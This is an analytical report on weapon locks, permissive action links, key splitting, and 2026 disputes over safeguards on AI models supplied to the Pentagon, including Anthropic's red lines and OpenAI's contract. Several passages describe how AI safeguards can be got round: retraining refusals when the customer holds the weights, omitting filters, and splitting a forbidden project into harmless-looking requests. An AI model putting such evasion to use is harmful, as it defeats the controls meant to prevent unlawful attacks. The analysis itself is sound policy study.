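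Standing down can also help one side, however. If drones guard parliament and plotters have two loyal battalions, the plotters gain by creating enough legal confusion to ground the drones. A foreign enemy might also invade while the drones are grounded. The more soldiers a country has replaced with machines, the closer a refusal comes to disarming it. Forethought would have AI systems refuse requests to help with a coup and also alert independent outsiders. An alert could bring in a court or parliament before the battalions move, but a false alert could itself start a crisis.

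The other common reply is to allow amendments but require several branches of government to approve them. A legislature, an executive and a court could together correct the rule about the border province, but a president alone could not remove the ban on firing at members of parliament. This works badly if one party controls all three branches. It can also protect a bad rule, since the party that wrote the border rule can block its repeal while it controls any one of them. The requirement is therefore much better suited to a few prohibitions that every party would want in opposition than to detailed rules about provinces, targets or distances.

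A government may also resist these limits because they slow it down. O'Keefe and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal, since a country that must prove its AI agents obey the law before using them could fall behind one that does not. Forethought's best argument against such resistance is that even powerful leaders do not know who will be able to seize power later, so they have reason to agree on protections now, though this reason is weaker for a party that is sure of winning every future election.

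## Locks on weapons and how they have fared

A law can require a legislature, a president and a court to approve every change to a drone's rules, but the drone will accept a change that only the president has approved unless its hardware or software checks for the other two approvals. Engineers have built checks of this kind into weapons since the 1960s, mostly to control who can fire a weapon or which missiles it can fire. Although these locks are not legal constraints, they are the closest precedent, because governments have relied on them against crews, thieves, allies and customers.

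### Coded locks and signed software

A coded lock stops a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The best-known example is the permissive action link, which keeps anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code held by higher authority. Its details are secret, so Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, drew on declassified documents and technical papers, and he admits that he still knows nothing definite about how the locks work.

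He did find some principles that apply to any lock on a weapon. The designer should find the one path that every use of the weapon has to take, and block it. Arkin's governor roughly follows this advice, since it sits between the control software and the weapons. The lock should also not contain the secret needed to arm the weapon, so that an attacker cannot learn it by taking the lock apart.

A lock should also allow only a few guesses. Bellovin reports that recent codes have 6 or 12 digits, and that the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong guesses. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so if the limit were ten guesses, a thief guessing at random would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking the weapon.

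Signed software also keeps the secret signing key out of the weapon, which stores only the key for checking the approving office's signatures. When the weapon starts, a small program that should be unalterable computes a short fingerprint of the main software and compares it with the signed one. Changing even a single character changes the fingerprint, so the check fails and the weapon does not start. The weapon also needs a record of the newest version it has accepted, so that it can reject last year's rules, whose signature is still valid.

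An enemy who captures the weapon and copies everything in it gets only the key for checking signatures, which cannot be used to sign. But the enemy also has the hardware that does the checking, can work on it for as long as it likes, and may be able to defeat it even if the signature cannot be forged.

### Splitting a key among five people

Whoever holds the signing key can approve any rule, so a government may prefer that no single person holds it. Bellovin notes that cryptographers have many ways to share control. One standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a formula and gives each person one value of that formula.

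Suppose the key is 7 and any three of five people should be able to recover it. The office that issues the shares picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and writes:

*f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²*

It gives the first holder *f*(1), the second *f*(2) and so on, and then destroys the formula.

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 12 | 21 | 34 | 51 | 72 |

Three points determine a curve of this type, so the first three holders can recover the key by calculating *3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7*. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two holders can draw a curve through their two points for every possible key, so they cannot tell which key is right. Real systems use enormous keys and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key. In this simple version, whoever combines three shares learns the whole key, so a careful designer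 would choose a method that lets the holders sign together without assembling it.

The number of shares required is a compromise. Assume each holder has an independent 10 percent chance of agreeing to an unlawful change and a 90 percent chance of being reachable when the army urgently needs a lawful one.

| Shares required | Chance that enough holders agree to an unlawful change | Chance that enough holders are reachable |
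|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three shares makes abuse unlikely and seldom leaves the army stuck with a faulty rule.

These figures do not hold if one person appoints all five holders and can dismiss them. Suppose the president wants to remove the ban on firing at members of parliament, and all five holders refuse. She dismisses them and asks each candidate to replace them whether he or she would approve the change. If one candidate in ten is willing, she will need to interview 30 on average to find three. The weapon then receives three valid shares and accepts the change, even though the mathematics has worked as designed.

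Dismissing a holder does not retrieve the number in that person's safe, so the president also needs someone to issue new shares. Designers could make it impossible to issue new shares, but then if three holders died in the same plane crash, nobody could ever correct the weapon's rules. Any sensible government will therefore keep an office that can replace lost shares. If the president controls that office, she can ignore the original five holders.

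A better arrangement would let the president appoint two holders, the opposition two and the supreme court one, and none of them could dismiss another's appointees. Even with the support of both presidential appointees, the president would need the agreement of one holder appointed by someone else. Arkin's two-person override lacks this protection because the preferred second code-holder is the operator's superior.

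### Permissive action links

In the 1950s the United States feared a Soviet armoured invasion of Western Europe and could not keep enough troops there to stop it. It relied instead on nuclear weapons, including artillery shells and land mines, and stationed many of them in allied countries. By law only the president could authorise their use, though presidents delegated some of that authority in case an attack killed them. According to Bellovin, Congress doubted that Washington had adequate control over the weapons in Europe, and the first motive for the locks was distrust of allies. The locks were also meant to guard against enemy states, terrorists and rogue American troops. President Kennedy ordered them in June 1962.

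The armed forces objected strongly because they resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted and feared that a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. *When your security is too secure*, a post on a cryptography mailing list, adds that senior generals disliked Kennedy and took the order as a personal slight, although it arose from worries about host countries and about Warsaw Pact troops overrunning the bases. The generals accepted the locks once they saw that they could place locked weapons closer to the front with less risk that the Soviets would capture and use them.

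In Matthias's argument, the owner of Watt's steam engine benefits from its governor. The American government benefits from permissive action links in the same way, because they restrain people it wants to restrain and give it more freedom to deploy its weapons.

According to a memorandum supporting Kennedy's order, the locks had limitations but would provide "further (and probably decisive) protection against individual psychotics" and deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons in a crisis. Bellovin also quotes a senior officer of the US Strategic Air Command who used to worry that his commander, General Power, was unstable and had the means to launch the force.

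Installing the locks took far longer than the order implied. Bellovin writes that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974, when the army and air force of one of those countries apparently confronted each other over American nuclear weapons. In 1981, half of permissive action links were still mechanical combination locks.

The well-known story that the launch code for American land-based missiles was 00000000 comes from Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command and control. In a 2004 column, which a blog reposted as *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013), Blair says he asked Robert McNamara, the defence secretary of the 1960s, about the locks on the Minuteman missiles. McNamara replied that he had personally seen to their installation and regarded them as essential. Blair suggests that McNamara did not know what had really happened.

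Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused permissive action links with other systems for controlling use, though Bellovin repeated the story about the code in his own slides two months later. The story rests on Blair's account and deserves some caution. If it is true, the officers in charge of the missiles installed the lock as ordered, then defeated it by choosing a code that everyone knew. An army that resented a legal constraint could similarly install Arkin's governor and set the minimum certainty to zero.

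Even a properly set permissive action link does not restrain the president. According to an article in War on the Rocks, these locks guard weapons in transit and storage and prevent unauthorized people from detonating them. On missiles in silos and submarines, crews unlock the warheads before fitting them. To order a strike, the president reads a response from a laminated card, and a duty officer at the Pentagon checks it. A match counts as proof that the order comes from the president or a successor, and the order then goes out.

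The check verifies who is giving the order but does not assess the target. It can fail to verify the person's identity because it depends on the right person having the card. Bellovin mentions that President Carter's codes once went to the dry cleaner's, and that the FBI accidentally took President Reagan's after he was shot.

Washington offered the technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. The Soviets declined it, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people", with the army, the KGB and a political officer sharing control of the weapons. Like a key divided among several holders, this arrangement could stop a rogue colonel. But all three ultimately answered to the same party leadership, so it offered little protection against misuse ordered by that leadership.

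### The Soviet warheads in Ukraine

Twenty years later the Soviet Union broke up, leaving its weapons in several new states. Ukraine hosted the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, count 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with more than 1,000 nuclear cruise missiles, and 2,883 tactical (short-range battlefield) weapons.

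Moscow kept control of launching. Only the Russian president had the briefcase and the code that activated the launch system. According to the official history of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, quoted by the Cato Institute, nobody denied that the authority to launch remained in Moscow. But Ukraine had the weapons themselves. In the book forum *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), Steven Pifer, who had negotiated with Ukraine as an American diplomat, recalled Ukrainian and Russian officials telling him that only Ukrainian personnel guarded the stored warheads. The historian Mariana Budjeryn, who had written otherwise, agreed with him.

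Russia did not rely on locks to protect the tactical weapons in Ukraine. General Evgenii Maslin, who headed the Russian directorate responsible for nuclear warheads from 1992, wrote that Russia's forces did not have a full set of permissive action links until 1993. Polina Sinovets infers that the tactical weapons in Ukraine probably had none, or that Russian officials could not be sure they did. Russia hurried to get the weapons back. When Ukraine briefly halted the transfers in early 1992, Russian officials warned that they might destroy the remaining weapons in place. The transfers resumed, and the last tactical weapons had left by that summer.

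The long-range weapons stayed longer. Sinovets and Budjeryn cite published expert estimates that Ukraine could gain control of them in 6 to 18 months. TIME reported during the dispute that senior Russian officers expected Ukraine to need six months to a year, and that Ukraine was going "all out" to break the codes. Those officers had a motive to cause alarm, because alarm put pressure on Ukraine to disarm. Sinovets and Budjeryn say that reports of Ukrainian interference with the system in 1993 are hard to corroborate or to distinguish from such pressure.

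The estimates were short partly because Ukrainians had built much of the equipment. The Pivdenmash factory had produced the SS-24 missiles. In Kharkiv, Khartron had designed guidance systems for another type of missile, and Monolit had made devices that blocked unauthorised access. According to another War on the Rocks article, this expertise mattered more than the inherited weapons. Blair dismissed the coded locks on the cruise missiles in Ukraine as "just gimmicks designed to buy time". The Soviet military also normally stored the bombers' nuclear weapons about a mile from the runways, so security depended a good deal on the guards' loyalty.

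Gaining control of the weapons would not have kept them useful for long. Ukraine had no plant to enrich uranium or make warheads, and its foreign ministry expected its existing warheads to reach the end of their service life in five to ten years. In 1993 the country's space agency put the cost of a new control and guidance system, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory at about $3 billion. The ministry estimated that reprocessing the material from old warheads would cost another $400 million to $500 million a year. The SS-24s could not hit anything closer than 2,700 kilometres, which ruled out European Russia. The older SS-19s had a more suitable range, but they ran on toxic, corrosive fuel and would expire in 1998.

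Russia could also withhold maintenance of the warheads, but this gave it limited power over Ukraine because it relied on Pivdenmash, a Ukrainian manufacturer, to service missiles on Russian territory.

The last strategic warheads left Ukraine in June 1996, about 54 months after the Soviet Union ended. That is three times the longest published estimate of how long the locks would have delayed Ukraine, so the locks alone cannot explain why it never took control of the weapons. Both President Leonid Kravchuk and Yuriy Kostenko, who led the faction most reluctant to disarm, later said that nobody had seriously considered taking control. The former chief of the Ukrainian general staff said that his officers were never asked to work out how to do it. Ukraine was poor, it faced isolation and sanctions if it kept the weapons, and it received security assurances and compensation for giving them up.

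Kravchuk feared that Russia might launch a missile from Ukraine and that Ukrainians would suffer the retaliation, so he asked for a "blocking button" that could stop a launch. Khartron's director told him that engineers could not add one without Russia's agreement. Instead, Kravchuk shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile forces in Ukraine. Mikhtyuk was supposed to ignore a launch order from Moscow unless Kravchuk confirmed it.

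Ukrainian officials told American diplomats that every launch required a second order. Budjeryn calls this a procedural veto because nothing in the equipment enforced it and it depended entirely on Mikhtyuk's loyalty. A wider agreement required the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to decide jointly, by special telephone, on any use of nuclear weapons, but only the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had the means to launch them. According to the president of Kazakhstan, Yeltsin then secretly decreed that he could skip the call in an emergency.

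### The limit on Ukraine's rocket launchers

Thirty years later Ukraine again had weapons that a more powerful country had restricted. The United States began sending it HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, in June 2022. The launcher can normally fire both guided rockets, which reach about 50 miles, and ATACMS, a much larger missile that reaches up to 186 miles. That December the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had secretly modified Ukraine's launchers so that they could not fire ATACMS.

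The Hill's *US secretly modified HIMARS for Ukraine* says the change affected all 20 launchers delivered by then, and that the newspaper's sources were unnamed US officials. When Task & Purpose asked, defence officials would not say whether they had altered the launchers or whether this was technically possible. The report therefore lacks official confirmation, but it fits President Biden's policy, stated in May, of not sending Ukraine rockets that could strike into Russia. TWZ's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* attributes that policy to fear of how the Kremlin would respond.

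The modification was a second safeguard, since the United States had not given Ukraine any ATACMS missiles. According to DW, it would also have blocked long-range missiles that Ukraine bought elsewhere. The 2022 reports cannot show how strong the lock was, because Ukraine had no long-range missiles to test it with.

Ukraine also had a good reason not to tamper with the launchers. It depended on the United States for more of the shorter-range rockets it was using to destroy Russian ammunition. Even if its engineers could have removed the limit, Washington might have noticed the first long-range shot and cut off the supply. An analyst told DW that the United States could reverse the modification. Washington could therefore have lifted the limit far more easily than Ukraine could, even though Ukraine had the launchers.

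### A fighter jet that needs American updates

The Netherlands owns its F-35 fighters and can fly them without asking anyone, but it depends on the United States for their software. In February 2026, Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said on a podcast of the radio station BNR that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone", according to a machine translation published by TWZ. Jailbreaking a phone means removing the maker's restrictions on what software it will run.

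Tuinman gave no details. The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot check the claim, and that the F-35 is now the Netherlands' only fighter. A minister in that position has an obvious reason to sound confident. Gadget Review's *Dutch Defense Chief Claims F-35 Can Be “Jailbroken Like an iPhone”* reports that security experts find the idea unrealistic, though a consumer technology site is a weak source on military aircraft.

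His claim also came during an argument about American intentions. The EurAsian Times' *F-35 Can Be “Jailbroken” Like iPhone If U.S. Withholds Software Upgrades* (2026) reports that nearly a year earlier, experts in several countries that had bought the jet worried that the Trump administration might use a "kill switch" to disable it. The United States could cause trouble without a secret switch by withholding updates. According to Gadget Review, an American-run network supplies the jet's software, its libraries of enemy threats, and the files that let it use new weapons.

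Even if Tuinman is right that Dutch engineers can get the F-35 to run their own software, they would still have to write that software, test it on an aircraft they cannot risk losing, and collect the information about new enemy radars that the United States now collects for them. They would have no equivalent of the thousands of people whose programs make jailbreaking a phone useful.

A jet without updates still works, however. Tuinman said the F-35 in its current state would still be better than other fighters, according to a translation quoted by TechSpot. He also called it a shared product and said the Americans need parts from Britain. Like Russia's need for Pivdenmash, this dependence gives the customers some power over the supplier, at least if they act together.

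### Possession, time, skill and supplies

| Case | Who set the restriction | Who held the weapon | What it was meant to prevent | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive action links | The US government | American and allied forces | Arming the weapon without a code | No unauthorised detonation has occurred, but some weapons had no lock for years |
| Soviet warheads | The Soviet Union, then Russia | Ukraine | A launch without Moscow's codes | Yes, though Ukraine never seriously tried to take control |
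| HIMARS launchers | The United States, reportedly | Ukraine | Firing long-range missiles | Ukraine had no such missiles when the reports appeared |
| F-35 software | The United States | The Netherlands | Changing the software without American help | No public test |

No government in these cases openly tried to defeat the lock on a weapon it held. Attempts may have stayed secret, since both the holder and the supplier would have reasons to keep quiet. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how strong any particular lock is, but better evidence of what governments believed about locks, because governments made some sacrifices to act on those beliefs.

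Russia plainly thought possession mattered more than codes when it rushed to remove the tactical weapons from Ukraine. In the published estimates, the locks on the long-range weapons would have delayed Ukraine only briefly, because it had the people who had built similar equipment. A country without organizations like Khartron and Monolit would have needed longer, so the same lock can hinder some governments much more than others.

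A lock is strongest on the day the weapon changes hands and weakens as the new holder studies it. Dependence on a supplier becomes a stronger constraint over time, because withholding updates and spare parts hardly matters on the first day but does more damage every year. Losing next year's software would not matter to generals planning to seize power within a week, but it would matter a great deal to a government planning a long war, which would also have enough time to remove a lock. To restrain a customer throughout, a supplier needs a lock for the first months and control over updates and spare parts for the years after.

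A legal constraint in a drone would probably fare much the same. A large country that designs and maintains its own drones has no supplier to punish it, so a lock on the constraint would restrain only its crews and perhaps its commanders. A small country that buys 50 drones abroad and needs new maps and threat data every month is in a much weaker position, because its supplier could refuse to send data to any drone whose constraint had been altered, and the fleet would gradually lose its value. If the drone relies on an AI model that runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier never hands over that part of the weapon.

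A supplier with this much power can also misuse it. The United States restricted Ukraine's launchers for a political reason, fear of escalation with Russia, and the same lock could have been used in a trade dispute. A customer that accepts a foreign lock to protect civilians has to trust the foreign government to use it for that purpose. The customer might reasonably prefer to buy from someone else or build a worse drone at home.

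### Why a valid code does not make an attack lawful

The lock on the modified HIMARS launchers does not distinguish lawful strikes from unlawful ones. By blocking the long-range missile, it prevents a strike on an ammunition depot 150 miles away, which may be lawful, but not a strike on a working hospital 40 miles away, which is almost certainly illegal. Permissive action links have the same limitation, because the right code arms the weapon whatever the target.

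A lock can easily check a code because it only has to test for a match, which requires no outside information. But whether an attack is lawful depends on who is in the targeted building, what they are doing and what the attacker expects to gain. A designer who blocks the one path that every shot has to take, as Bellovin recommends, may still lack a reliable way to decide when to open it.

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, tried to combine the two kinds of device by proposing a weapon that stays locked until the target's own characteristics release it. Sensors record details such as the target's location, behaviour and markings. The weapon combines these into a "codified key" with a time stamp and a label for the target, such as hostile or neutral, combatant or noncombatant. The key triggers one of several rules, which may allow the attack, forbid it or refer it to a human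 to carry out. If a key triggers two rules at once, the weapon waits for a new key.

Musandu's key is a description of the target, so anyone who can deceive the sensors or change the labels can produce a valid one. In this it differs from a permissive action link on a nuclear weapon, whose secret code a thief cannot work out by looking at the weapon. Musandu himself lists "induced attacks", in which tampering or deception sets off the weapon, among the kinds of attack the design would make possible. He also includes the owner's ethics and worldview among the things that set the rules, and holds that an autonomous weapon can be only as ethical as its owner. His paper reports no test of the design.

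Locks are more useful for protecting a constraint's rules than for replacing them. Splitting a key among holders with different employers can prevent a defence minister from changing the list of protected hospitals alone. But if the minister reports that a hospital has become a barracks, the holders still have to decide whether to believe the report before they sign the change.

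## Safeguards in AI models supplied to armed forces

Armed forces already use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to analyse intelligence and support operations. A minister who wanted to pass off a hospital as a barracks could ask one to draft a false intelligence report. Whether the model complied would depend on the safeguards its developer chose and on whether the minister's staff could remove them.

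These safeguards limit what a model writes. They do not directly control whether a weapon fires, so they are not constraint layers. But in 2026 they led to a public dispute between the US government and one of its suppliers over who may restrict the military use of software.

### Four safeguards and who controls them

A developer that sells a model to an army can restrict its use in four ways:

- trained refusals, the model's learned tendency to decline certain requests;
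- filters, separate programs that read the requests or the answers and block some of them;
- contract terms, in which the customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes;
- hosting, in which the supplier runs the model on servers it controls and the customer sends requests over a network.

A trained refusal would stop the false hospital report only if the model could detect that it was false. A filter could block the request even if the model would have complied. The contract would not block the request, but it would give the supplier grounds to sue or cancel afterwards. If the supplier hosted the model, it could update the filters, watch for misuse as far as the contract allowed, and cut off the service.

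Control over most of these depends on who holds the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

| Safeguard | If the supplier hosts the model | If the customer holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The supplier decides what the model refuses | The customer can retrain the model |
| Filters | The supplier runs and updates them | The customer can leave them out |
| Contract terms | The supplier may notice a breach | The supplier depends on someone reporting a breach |
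| Cutting off service | The supplier can do it at once | The supplier can only withhold later versions |

An army that has a model's weights can copy them and run the model on computers with no connection to the supplier, and the supplier cannot recall them. The supplier still has some power over the army, much as the United States has over owners of the F-35, because the model will fall behind without new versions. Even then, the army can still use the old model to write false reports.

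A customer does not gain this much freedom just by holding the servers. In November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal, worth about $300 million, for the Maven Smart System, battlefield software from the American company Palantir that can help identify targets. The Polish defence minister said that Poland would "hold all the tools and all the keys in our hands", a claim that nobody outside the deal has checked. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* objects that hosting the servers in Poland does not settle who writes the software, who updates it, or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave in the third year.

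A supplier can also be unable to see how an army uses its model even if it has not handed over the weights, as happened with Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. The Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov's monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic has no direct view of what the Pentagon does with the model and no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which left it with its contract and any refusals it had trained into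 the model.

### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans, which became known as Anthropic's two red lines. The Pentagon did not object to these restrictions at first, and its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting while they were in place.

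In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. According to the District Court, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two red lines. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy memorandum ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

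Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By the company's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

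Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Defence contractors had to certify that they were not using Claude in military work, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

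The Pentagon first tried to rewrite the restriction by changing the contract. When that failed, it sought to leave the restriction out by turning to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the migration was still under way on 11 September, nine days after the 180 days ran out on 2 September. In the meantime, the military had used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

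A government eager to drop a supplier therefore needed about seven months to replace it, far longer than the sixty days in the example of the plotting generals. But those generals could not use their drones for unlawful attacks while they waited, whereas Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its red lines during the seven months. The red lines limited the Pentagon only when it chose to respect them or Claude happened to refuse.

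### Each side's reasons

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he meant it, Anthropic's prohibitions on these uses would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. The Pentagon objected instead to a private company holding a veto over uses that the law permits.

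That objection is serious because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank sympathetic to the administration, Thayer (2026) adds a practical concern that when the supplier of a critical tool reserves control over lawful uses, commanders cannot be certain the tool will work when they need it. They must also consider the supplier's opinions, and not only the enemy's, when they plan.

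The restrictions may also extend beyond two red lines. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker. He argued that weapons suppliers can't rely on a model they aren't allowed to use to develop weapons. His list is longer than the one in the court record, perhaps because Anthropic had offered to drop its other restrictions in a deal the two sides never completed.

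Anthropic gave a different reason for each red line. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. This was a claim about the product's limits, not an attempt to set military policy. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

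The surveillance red line is harder to defend in this way, because Anthropic's complaint was partly that AI makes possible forms of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic may well be right, but a democracy would normally leave its legislature to close that gap. The best reply is that an "any lawful use" term also bypasses the legislature if the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful, as they did when they approved waterboarding in 2002. Such opinions have later been withdrawn, which gives a company some reason to want a limit that does not depend on them.

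None of this explains why the Pentagon needed to call Anthropic a risk when it could have just stopped buying from it. Hegseth's two threats are also hard to reconcile, since he proposed to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

### Two courts and two definitions of risk

The government had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

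In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin first ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, and on 27 August gave it summary judgment on most of its claims. The statute in her case defines a supply chain risk as a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Lin rejected the idea that a supplier openly enforcing its contract fits that description. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon's original risk assessment had assumed that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once the model was running in a national security system. By August the government had largely abandoned this argument, and nobody disputed that Anthropic had no such access. After the designation, the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic and had written "we are very close here", which Lin found inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

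In Washington, however, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model.

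On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The two judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But they held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

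Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's reading matters beyond this one company. If training a model to decline a task counts as manipulating it, then a law-following AI, trained to refuse illegal orders from the government, would seem to fit the same definition. The Pentagon could choose to exclude such a model, and its contractors would then have to stop using it in their Pentagon work. That gives suppliers a strong commercial reason to leave out any refusal a defence secretary might dislike. In a brief to the court, seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations similarly warned that no company could keep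 a promise of safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expected the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,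 2026).

News outlets had reported no decision by early December 2026. The Pentagon could therefore still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while other federal agencies were free to use it.

### What OpenAI's agreement would stop

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the Pentagon use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI nevertheless claims three red lines: its models may not be used to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as those in social credit systems. It relies on several safeguards to enforce these limits.

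| Term | What it would stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | Putting the model on board a drone that has to work without a network | Sending the model's output from a server to people or connected weapons |
| OpenAI's own filters and safety software | Requests that the software recognises as crossing a red line | A forbidden project split into harmless-looking requests |
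| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Uses that break those requirements | Uses for which no law or policy requires human control |
| No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | Deliberate tracking, including with personal data bought from companies | Information about Americans that the Pentagon collects unintentionally |
| OpenAI engineers and researchers with security clearances | Misuse that they notice and report | Misuse in work that they do not see |
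| OpenAI's right to terminate after a breach | Further use of the hosted model | The breach itself |

OpenAI accepted weaker contract terms than Anthropic but kept far more technical control. OpenAI says it can run and update its own filters and independently verify that the Pentagon respects the red lines. Anthropic had no way to do that with Claude Gov. If a commander asked a model to plan an unlawful attack, OpenAI's arrangement would be more likely to stop him, provided the software recognised the request as unlawful.

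OpenAI argues that hosting its models on remote servers prevents them from powering fully autonomous weapons, which would need the model on board. This is persuasive for a drone that flies where the enemy jams radio signals, but less so for a weapon with a reliable connection, which could receive its targets from a model on a server.

The contract's passage on weapons also covers less than OpenAI's public promise. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles OpenAI published in July, under which its contracts do not allow its technology to be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract bans this only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today,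 so later changes would not loosen it. The passage it published does cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its 2023 date, but the clause on human control is undated. A future defence secretary could argue that it refers to whatever policy is in force at the time.

Anthropic had doubted that its red lines would hold in the contracts the Pentagon offered. It also complained that surveillance law is out of date, which applies to any agreement that defines misuse by reference to existing law. OpenAI partly addressed this concern on 2 March, when it announced additional contract language that rules out the deliberate tracking of Americans, including through commercially acquired data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. But the added language prohibits only "intentional" or "deliberate"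 surveillance, and Anthropic had warned that a model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

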